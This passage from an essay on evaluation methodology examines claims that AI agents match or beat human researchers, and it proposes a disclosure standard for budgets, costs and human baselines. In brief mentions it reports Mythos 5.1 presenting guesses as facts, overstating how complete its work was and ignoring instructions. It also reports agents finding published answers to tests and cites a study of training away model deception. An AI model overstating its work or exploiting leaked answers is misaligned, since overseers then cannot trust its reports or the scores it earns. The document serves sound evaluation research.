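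If those two rates hold for Mythos Preview, its overall success depends on the share s of research decisions that are detours:

0.64·s + 0.20·(1 − s) = 0.5

The model and the researchers would choose equally well overall if s, the share of decisions in which the researchers go wrong, were about 0.68. If s is lower, the researchers choose better. Anthropic warns that the test isn't a like-for-like comparison and uses it mainly to track progress between models, which is a sound use.

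### Human-hour thresholds in system cards

A system card describes a developer's tests of a new model. Anthropic's cards have included AI research tasks that a model passes by beating a score tied to, for example, 8 or 40 hours of skilled human work. As with time horizons, the hours describe the person's work, not the model's.

Passing a few long tasks is weak evidence of a long time horizon. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Mythos Preview completed two of three tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. It infers that the model's 50% time horizon probably exceeds 40 hours, and estimates it at 87 hours by extrapolating from an earlier model. Three tasks are too few to support this inference. A model that succeeds on only a fifth of such tasks would still pass at least two out of three about one time in ten. METR said only that Mythos Preview's horizon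 was at least 16 hours.

By September 2026, Anthropic had stopped running many of these tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that recent models have "crossed the highest human baselines" on many of them. But it also concludes that Mythos 5.1 is not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones.

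Both statements can be true because the tasks come with a goal and an automatic score. In daily use, Anthropic's staff found that Mythos 5.1 often presented guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and ignored important instructions. METR tested the model over ten business days and reached a similar view. It found the model particularly impressive on a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun, but thought Anthropic might have trained its models for similar tasks. Mythos 5.1 was below expert level on the two evaluations that needed the most judgment, an open-ended research report and a test of conceptual arguments.

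Anthropic has since built CoBench, a test closer to its staff's real work. A model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 falls short. It scored slightly below the older Opus 5, perhaps because it ran shorter investigations on the same token budget.

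The human-hour thresholds also leave out cost. By contrast, a criterion in Anthropic's own policy on automated research is whether models could replace all its researchers at a cost within a factor of five of the human cost. At $150 an hour, 40 hours of human work cost $6,000, but a model run that cost $60,000 and reached the same score would still pass the human-hour threshold.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that, on many automatically scored AI research tasks, recent Claude models beat the best human results Anthropic uses for comparison, but not the claim that they can do a week of a researcher's work.

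### The 52-fold speed-up

In Anthropic's best-known task of this kind, a model has to speed up code for training a small AI model as much as possible, and the code must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times, and Anthropic concludes that Claude has become "superhuman" at this part of research.

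The person's fourfold speed-up is two doublings and the model's 52-fold speed-up is 5.7, so it is misleading to divide 52 by 4 and conclude that the model is 13 times as good as a person. If the person kept doubling the speed every two to four hours, they would reach 52 times in roughly 11 to 23 hours. Later gains are usually harder to find, so a real person might need weeks or might never get there. Anthropic gives only one point on the human curve, which isn't enough to show whether or when a person would reach 52 times.

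Anthropic warns in a footnote that the speed-up also depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and that nobody should read it as a real-world training speed-up. In the NanoGPT speedrun, where people had already made training more than 22 times faster, METR's best agent gained only about 1.5%. The model and task were different, but a 52-fold speed-up clearly requires starting code that nobody has optimised much.

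Anthropic does not state in the essay how long Mythos Preview worked, how many tokens it used or how many tries it had. It also does not explain whether it estimated the four to eight hours or timed people on the task, and if it timed people, how many.

Despite these gaps, 52 against 4 is enough to show that the model can go far beyond a person's one-day result, since no plausible timing error or lucky run would account for the difference. But the evaluator needs the agent's budget to show that the model does more than a person per hour or per dollar. If Mythos Preview had worked for 40 hours, a person who kept up the early pace would have overtaken it well before then.

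### Automated alignment researchers against 28 people

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, compared agents with people on the less mechanical job of devising training methods that correct a model's unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. A method's score is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. People proposed methods for seven of the ten kinds of failure in the study, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven.

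The 28 researchers had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. They submitted 30 proposals and had up to eight hours for each. They could use AI assistants to help find papers and write up the idea, but the idea had to be their own, and they could not run experiments. Chen and colleagues then implemented each proposal and trained the model with it three times from different random starting points.

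For each failure, five agents running on Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They trained a model with each method for about half an hour on an Nvidia H200 graphics processor, saw the scores, read one another's results and tried again. In all, they scored roughly 150 methods.

The decisive mismatch was in feedback, because the agents could learn from about 150 scores and the people from none. The people had at least as much money. Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost at most $960. The 150 training runs took about 75 processor hours, which would add about $190 at the price TasteVal used for an H100, and probably somewhat more for an H200. A single human proposal cost up to $1,200 at the researchers' pay of $150 an hour.

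The scoring rule made this worse for people. Each failure has three to five benchmarks, and the overall score is their geometric mean, which is zero if any one benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores 0, although its arithmetic mean is 53%. An agent that sees this result can improve its method on the third benchmark in its next attempt. The rules also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. On three of the seven failures, no human proposal both passed that check and scored above zero.

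Without feedback, the agents would probably have lost to the best human idea on several failures, which could have reversed the result. They took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human proposal, not counting the literature review they received beforehand. At an even pace, they would have received scores for about 20 methods by then. On the four failures where a valid human proposal scored above zero, they took 8.6 hours, which is longer than any person had for a proposal, although five agents were working at once.

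In another experiment in the study, Chen and colleagues started 30 new agent runs from the human proposals and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents may not need human guidance, but the result also fits the view that the human ideas were good enough and only needed testing. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the agents were free to drop a human idea that wasn't working. On deception, at least, the best human proposal and the best agent method both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a plain question.

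The choice of statistic also enlarged the agents' reported lead. In a chart announcing the study, Anthropic showed agents closing 85% of the deception gap and people closing 20%. The 85% is an average of the best results from several complete agent searches, while the 20% is an average across six people's proposals. Anthropic also reports in the announcement that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. Depending on how one reads that percentage, the best person closed between 62% and 71% of the gap, and the agents' lead was 14 to 20 points instead of 65.

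Luck probably accounts for only part of that lead. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had random noise with a standard deviation of 3 points (an invented figure), the top-scoring method would appear about 8 points better than it was, which is less than the 14-point lead. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this upward bias. They also decline to treat the study as a direct comparison, because people could not revise their ideas, and Anthropic repeats that warning. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for a division of labour in which agents find promising methods and people refine them.

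A fairer test would give people a processor and access to the same scores for 48 hours. Another would need far fewer resources and would compare the human proposals with each agent's first method, before it had seen any results.

An earlier Anthropic experiment gave people more time. Two researchers spent about a week trying to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one, and recovered roughly 23% of the performance lost by using the weak supervisor. Agents recovered 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. Two 40-hour weeks at $150 an hour cost $12,000, so the agents had ten times the hours but only one and a half times the money, not counting any computing the people used. The two researchers would have had to quadruple their progress with another $6,000 to catch up. That seems unlikely, so the claim that agents did better still holds at equal cost, but whether it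 holds at equal hours is unknown. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

### Mathematics and programming contests

Contests seem to solve the problem of unequal time because all entrants have the same time limit. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had scored 35 out of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Both models worked within the students' two sessions of four and a half hours. In September, OpenAI reported that its models had solved all 12 problems of the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest for university teams, within the five-hour limit. The best human team solved 11.

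A shared clock limits only wall-clock time. An ICPC team has three people and one computer, while a company can run as many copies of a model as it can pay for. A thousand copies working for five hours do 5,000 hours of work. Google DeepMind described its Olympiad model as exploring many possible solutions at once, but neither company stated how much computing it used.

Even a weak solver can produce a correct solution if enough copies run in parallel, but the system then has to recognise which solution is correct. This is easier in a programming contest, where the organisers' computer checks each submission, than in a mathematics contest, where students hand in one proof and learn the result later.

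The margins in these contests were small. OpenAI beat the best ICPC team by one problem, so the unstated amount of computing could easily have decided who came first. The Olympiad score of 35 is accurately described as "gold-medal level", but it was exactly the minimum for gold that year. Some students scored full marks, so it would be false to claim that the AI did better than the best students.

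The undisclosed computing matters less for a claim about speed, because someone who needs a solution within five hours may not care how many processors produced it. The contest results show that these systems could solve such problems by the deadline with an unknown amount of computing, but not that one copy of a model reasons as well as one contestant.

### Ranking agents among competition entrants

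Some evaluators run agents on finished competitions and work out where they would have placed. OpenAI's MLE-bench, released in 2024, does this with 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. The best agent in the original study used OpenAI's o1-preview and did well enough for at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the contests. With eight attempts at each contest, it reached 34.1%.

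Kaggle awards bronze medals to roughly the top 40% of teams in its smallest contests but only the top 10% in its largest, so the same medal stands for different levels of skill. The agents normally had 24 hours and one graphics processor, whereas Kaggle contests often run for months. But human entrants were limited to the methods of their day, while the agents' models were trained on later text, possibly including discussions of the winning solutions. OpenAI also had to create new test sets for many of the contests because Kaggle keeps the originals secret, so agents and people were often scored on different data. With large mismatches in both directions, medal rates are useful for comparing agents with each other but are a poor measure of how agents compare with people.

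The *AgentDS Technical Report* describes a competition with a much clearer mismatch in favour of people. Twenty-nine teams of up to four had ten days to work on 17 data-science challenges, such as detecting insurance fraud. They could use any AI tools and submit up to 100 solutions per challenge. After the competition, the researchers gave three agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.7, ten minutes per challenge. The agents would have placed 9th, 10th and 11th. The researchers conclude that agents still fall well short of the best teams and that this challenges "the narrative of complete automation".

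A team that divided its ten days evenly would have had about 14 hours for each challenge, or 85 times as long as the agents. The best agent scored 0.510 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best team scored 0.860. Opus 4.7 scored 0.391 when it had to write its solution in a single response without testing it, so ten minutes of testing and revising in the best scaffold added about 0.12. That left a gap of 0.35 to the best team, and the study has no runs long enough to show whether several hours would close it. Giving the agents as much time as the teams could reverse the result, so the evidence supports only a claim about what agents do in ten minutes.

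The ranking also contains a mismatch that favours agents. On each challenge, a team's score depends on its rank among those who submitted a solution:

score = (n + 1 − rank) ÷ n

Here n is the number of teams that submitted, and a team that skipped the challenge gets zero. The overall score averages the challenges within each of six industries and then averages the industries. A team that won both banking challenges and skipped everything else would score 1 ÷ 6, or about 0.17, which is above the median team's 0.156. Many teams evidently skipped a lot of challenges, but the agents attempted all of them. The best agent's average of 0.51 puts it near the middle of the teams that submitted solutions, which is less impressive than ranking ninth out of 29.

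The agents also used a newer model than any available to the teams in October 2025. Since no team had to work without AI, the competition can't support the researchers' further claim that people and AI together outperform people alone.

### The four claims side by side

The table takes one example of each kind of claim.

| Published claim | What people had | What agents had | What remains undisclosed | Strongest supported sentence |
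|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude is "superhuman" at speeding up training code | 4 to 8 hours for a fourfold speed-up | Unknown budget for a 52-fold speed-up | Agent's time, tokens and tries; how many people were timed, if any | On one task, Mythos Preview went far beyond what a skilled person is expected to reach in a day. |
| Claude "outscored" 28 safety researchers | Up to 8 hours per proposal, no experiments | Five agents, up to 48 hours, about 150 scored methods | How people would have done with feedback | After many scored trials, agents found better methods than people proposed without any. |
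| OpenAI's models solved more ICPC problems than any team | 5 hours, three people, one computer | 5 hours, unknown number of parallel copies | Tokens, processors and cost | With unstated computing, the models solved one more problem than the best team by the same deadline. |
| Agents fall well short of the best AgentDS teams | 10 days, up to four people, any AI tools | 10 minutes per challenge | Hours each team worked; agents' scores with more time | In ten minutes per challenge, the best agent did about as well as a typical team that submitted a solution. |

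## What a report must state

Readers can't tell how much work Anthropic's model needed to achieve its 52-fold speed-up, or how much OpenAI's models needed to win their programming contest, because neither company published the agents' budgets. Such gaps are common, even in papers that other researchers use as references.

### What published evaluations leave out

Two reports gave scores about ten points apart for what seemed to be the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe spending an afternoon trying to decide which score to cite, without success. The reports had used different scaffolds, and the official scaffold had changed in the meantime.

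They then checked 12 well-known papers that introduced benchmarks, eight for agents and four for models answering questions or writing short programs. Each paper got 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none in each of five fields.

| Field | Agent benchmarks | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, tools, stopping rule and environment | 0.44 | does not apply |
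| Model and its settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models. One came closest, giving the number of calls to the model but not the tokens used or dollars spent. None identified the exact software environment either, so someone who repeats the test may unknowingly use a different one.

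The audit was small, and one person did all the scoring. For two of the agent papers, including the one on MLE-bench, the auditor read only the abstract and the code repository's introduction, so may have missed details in the full text. Later papers that use these benchmarks may disclose more than the original ones. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found many omissions but no false statements, which suggests that a good template would help more than stricter enforcement.

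*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), a much larger project with 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, also found that evaluators rarely report costs. On one web-browsing benchmark, two combinations of model and scaffold differed by only two percentage points in accuracy, but one cost $171 to test and the other $1,577. Earlier results were also hard to compare, because evaluators had tested four or more of the listed models with the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

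The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release, so a dollar figure without a date soon becomes hard to interpret. The leaderboard therefore shows accuracy against both dollars and tokens, and Kapoor and colleagues state the date of their prices.

Descriptions of human baselines have similar gaps. Wei and colleagues turned their recommendations on designing, running and reporting baselines into a checklist, which they used to review 115 baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, cites their work in noting that developers often claim a model scores "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were. The standard requires a report to describe who the people were, how they were recruited, what results they got, how their test differed from the model's, and how the evaluators got them to perform well. If there is no human baseline,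 the report should explain why and offer another comparison.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with that standard. All three developers gave some of the recommended details, but often inconsistently, and a few details were missing from every report.

Official guidance is recent and voluntary. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on automated tests. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers agents as well as language models and has a section on reporting results. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advised evaluators to report the reasoning-effort setting, the number of trials and how they combined the trials, and to keep complete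 logs with the model version, provider and settings. The network's advice does not formally cover agents, so it includes no rule for matching an agent's budget to a person's.

### The disclosure table

A report that compares people with agents should state the following items for both. Items in plain text are the minimum, and those in italics are desirable but not essential.

| Item | People | Agent | Reason for the minimum |
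|---|---|---|---|
| Who or which model | Number, experience and recruitment; *pay scheme, how many declined* | Model version, provider, reasoning effort, scaffold version and run dates; *exact software environment* | "Human level" depends on which humans, and providers can change a model without renaming it. |
| Prior knowledge | Familiarity with the project, paid preparation; *practice on similar tests* | Whether tasks or solutions were public; *results of a search for leaked answers* | A newcomer may need many times as long as an insider, and a model may have seen the solution. |
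| Instructions | Differences from the agent's instructions; *full text, answers to questions* | Differences from the people's instructions; *full text, including the scaffold's prompts* | A hint that only one side receives can decide the result. |
| Tools | Software, internet, AI assistants, access to scores; *log of assistant use* | Software, internet, access to scores; *log of tool use* | Someone who sees scores can correct mistakes that others never notice. |
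| Time rule | Limit, which hours count, average hours used; *elapsed, active and unattended hours* | Limit, which hours count, average hours used; *delays at the provider* | The same attempt can last 10 hours or 28, depending on which hours count. |
| Token cap | Does not apply; *tokens used by AI assistants* | Cap, what counts towards it, average use; *use in each run* | A low cap can make an agent fail a task that it could do. |
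| Experiment compute | Processor type, number and hours; *hours in use* | Processor type, number and hours; *hours in use* | More processors allow more experiments in the same time. |
| Attempts | Number started and number reported; *practice attempts* | Number started and number reported; *tuning runs* | The best of ten attempts can look like a typical one. |
| Selection rule | Which attempts and submissions count, and which scores guided the choice | Which runs and submissions count, and which scores guided the choice | Choosing by the final score rewards luck. |
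| Failures and exclusions | Dropouts and discarded attempts, with reasons | Crashes, refusals, cheating and discarded runs, with reasons; *failures by type* | Leaving out one side's failures raises its average. |
| Full cost | Pay, preparation, computing and review; *cost of recruitment* | Model use, computing and review, with the date of the prices; *cost of tuning the scaffold* | Two sides with equal hours can have very different costs. |
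| Limits reached | Share of attempts that reached each limit; *scores saved during the attempt* | Share of runs that reached each limit; *scores saved during the run* | If a limit stopped many attempts, a larger budget might change the result. |

A report should state the reasoning-effort setting, because the highest one is not always best. Kapoor and colleagues found that more effort failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The report should also state how many tokens were actually used, because OpenAI does not publish the token budgets behind its effort settings.

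Filling in the row on failures often requires reading the logs. On three of the benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents ran into a problem with the set-up, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. These problems did not necessarily cause the failures, but a reader who sees only the success rate would blame the agent for every failure. They also found in the logs that one scaffold contained examples from the test itself, and discarded its results. NIST recommends reviewing logs for cheating and setting common rules for what agents may do on each benchmark.

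If people grade the work, the report should also describe the graders. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues manually reviewed 284 papers on evaluating long texts and found that researchers widely under-reported how they set up their human evaluations.

### A completed example

Suppose a laboratory tests an agent on ten private machine-learning tasks, each scored from 0 to 100. All names and figures here are invented.

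| Item | People | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who or which model | 20 engineers from an agency, two per task, each with at least three years' experience | Model M, August version, from its developer's own service; high reasoning effort; scaffold S 2.1; runs from 1 to 12 September |
| Prior knowledge | New to the tasks; two hours of paid reading on the topic | Tasks and solutions never public |
| Instructions | Same task text | Same task text, plus a list of the scaffold's commands |
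| Tools | Editor, internet, practice scores; no AI assistants | Command line, internet, practice scores |
| Time rule | 8 hours elapsed, in one day; average use 7.6 hours | 8 hours elapsed; average use 5.1 hours |
| Token cap | Does not apply | 20 million, including rereading; average use 9 million |
| Experiment compute | One H100 for 8 hours | One H100 for 8 hours |
| Attempts | 20 started, 20 reported | 66 started, 60 reported (six per task) |
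| Selection rule | Each person chose one submission without seeing its final score; average of both people | The agent chose one submission without seeing its final score; average of all six runs |
| Failures and exclusions | Two people gave up early; their last submissions count | Six runs lost to provider outages and repeated; two refusals, scored 0 |
| Full cost per attempt | $960 pay + $240 reading + $20 processor + $60 review = $1,280 | $85 model use + $20 processor + $60 review = $165, at September prices |
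| Limits reached | 11 of 20 people still improving in the last hour | 9 of 60 runs reached the token cap; none reached the time limit |

The agent averages 58 points and the engineers average 55. To estimate the uncertainty, the laboratory subtracts the engineers' average from the agent's on each task. The ten differences have a mean of 3 points and a standard deviation of 10, so the 95% interval is

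3 ± 2.26 × 10 ÷ √10 ≈ 3 ± 7

or from −4 to 10. The factor 2.26 is the standard one for ten measurements. The laboratory can't treat its 60 runs as 60 independent measurements, because six runs on the same task say little about how the agent would do on other tasks. Running the agent another hundred times on each task would therefore narrow the interval much less than adding new tasks.

The results sentence could then read:

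> On ten private machine-learning tasks, agent M averaged 58 points and experienced engineers new to the tasks averaged 55 (difference 3, 95% interval −4 to 10). Both had up to eight hours, one H100 and one submission per attempt, and the agent also had a cap of 20 million tokens. An attempt cost about $165 for the agent and $1,280 for an engineer.

The last row of the table affects what readers can conclude from this result. If the token cap changed the agent's score, it probably lowered it, so the cap does not weaken a claim that the agent did at least as well as the engineers. But over half of the engineers were still improving when time ran out, so the result does not show who would lead after 16 hours.

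The cost also depends on what the laboratory counts. If its staff spent 40 hours tuning the scaffold at $120 an hour, that adds $4,800, or $80 for each of the 60 reported runs. A customer who used the same scaffold for 10,000 jobs would pay about 50 cents per job for the tuning. The laboratory should therefore list this cost separately and let readers decide how to spread it.

### How strong a claim the disclosures allow

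To claim that an agent "matches" people, the evaluator has to choose a margin, meaning the largest shortfall that would not matter in practice, and show that the interval excludes any larger shortfall. Finding no statistically significant difference is not enough, because a study with only three tasks might give an interval from −20 to 20, which is compatible with a large loss. With a margin of 5 points, the laboratory can say that agent M at least matches the engineers, because the lower end of its interval is −4. It can't say so with a margin of 3. In either case, it can't say that the agent is better, because the interval includes zero.

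An evaluator who picks the margin after seeing the results can always pick one that supports the conclusion they want. The international network describes preregistration, in which researchers fix their methods and aims before collecting data, as best practice for AI evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) also lists a reported plan among the steps to complete before a test starts. The plan should state the margin, the selection rule and the permitted reasons for discarding an attempt.

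In the table below, "matches" means "does at least as well, within the stated margin". Each claim is stronger than the one above it and also requires the disclosures listed above it, except that an equal-cost claim does not require equal hours.

| Permissible wording | What the report must disclose |
|---|---|
| "The agent scored higher in this setup." | Both scores, both sides' budgets, attempts and selection rule |
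| "With these budgets, the agent matches these people on tasks of this kind." | How the evaluator chose the tasks, whether they were public, all exclusions, the interval and the margin |
| "The agent matches these people when both have eight hours." | The same time rule, number of submissions and access to scores for both; other differences in tools and instructions; limits reached |
| "The agent matches experts when both have eight hours." | Evidence that the people were experts in these particular tasks, had time to prepare and had good reason to try hard |
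| "The agent matches experts at equal cost, at $1,280 per attempt." | Every cost on both sides, including failures and review, with wages and dated prices; expert results at that budget |

Many reports inadvertently present an average over the tasks tested as the expected score on new tasks of the same kind. That is justified only if the tested tasks are a fair sample of that kind. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of reporting results can conflate different notions of performance, such as these two, or misstate the uncertainty.

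The invented study supports the first three statements, assuming that it passes this test and that the laboratory fixed the 5-point margin in advance. It does not support the fourth, because three years in machine learning and two hours of reading do not make someone an expert in a particular task's topic. The laboratory should write "experienced engineers new to the tasks".

With the same change, the report can make the equal-cost claim, even though the two sides spent different amounts. The agent matched the engineers for $165, so it could also match them on a budget of $1,280 by leaving the rest unspent. The report must state the budget, because with $10,000 per side the engineers could work much longer, and nobody has measured what they or the agent would achieve.

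A claim that an agent falls short of people needs just as much support. If many runs reached a limit, the report can state only that the agent scored lower within that limit. The ten-minute limit in AgentDS, for example, was too short to show what its agents can't do.

The table should not use "superhuman" or "human-level" because neither term identifies the people or their budget. A writer who wants to claim that an agent has outperformed every human can give the best human result and how long it took.

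### When full disclosure is difficult

Recording the agent's settings costs little, although cost is the most common objection to reporting. Moghadasi and Ghaderi added about 30 lines to each of two existing scaffolds so that they save a standard record at the end of every run, and they estimate that each further record costs practically nothing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* comes with a three-page template. For the human baseline, a timesheet and a short note on why each person stopped would cover most of what evaluators tend to lose.

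Some desirable items are expensive, such as longer human attempts or reruns with a higher token cap. The international network acknowledges that evaluators with little money have to set priorities and says it is an open question which items should come first. A sensible order starts with what can't be reconstructed later, such as discarded attempts, the hours people worked and the model version. An evaluator who didn't record an item can write "not recorded" and make a weaker claim.

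Withholding details also costs money, because other researchers may have to repeat the work. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on their runs and published all the logs, so others can study the agents' behaviour without paying to repeat the runs. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes an independent reproduction that cost $46,000 for 242 agent runs, each covering a whole benchmark.

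A more serious objection is that disclosure exposes private tasks. Agents with internet access can find published answers, and Kapoor and colleagues recorded eight cases of this. But hardly any of the minimum items require publishing the tasks. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that transparency should cover procedures, credentials and tests of validity, but not necessarily the questions in current use. Evaluators can publish the number of tasks, their general subjects, the range of human times and the scoring method. They can also release one example left out of the test, as Jaffe and Sherburn did for TasteVal. Full logs usually contain the tasks, so evaluators may have to withhold the logs until they retire the test.

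Developers may also want to keep their prompts, scaffolds and running costs private. Publishing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a text, lets them prove later which prompt they used without revealing it now. For costs and computing, a range is often enough, provided the claim holds even at the end of the range that is worst for it. If the invented laboratory disclosed only that a run cost between $100 and $400, its equal-cost claim would still hold, because even $400 is well below $1,280. A range from $500 to $5,000 would not support the claim.

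A ratio discloses less about a laboratory's costs than a range does, but it is also less useful to readers. For example, "the agent cost at most a third as much as an engineer" describes only the laboratory's own costs. An employer who pays engineers $40 an hour can't adapt that ratio without knowing the baseline engineers' wage and hours. Human costs are rarely a trade secret, so the laboratory can publish them in full and give the agent's cost as a ratio with an upper limit.

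If even a range would reveal too much, the developer can give the details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that party's statement in the report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends this for information that could help someone misuse a model, and it would also work for commercial secrets. The third party should state what it saw and what it confirmed, for example "we read the logs of all runs, and no more than 50 copies of the model worked at once". A general assurance that the test was fair would not help readers judge the budget. Readers also need to know who paid for the check and whether the developer could have stopped its publication.

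A developer who accepts none of these arrangements can still publish the score, but the sentence reporting it should include the words "with undisclosed computing".
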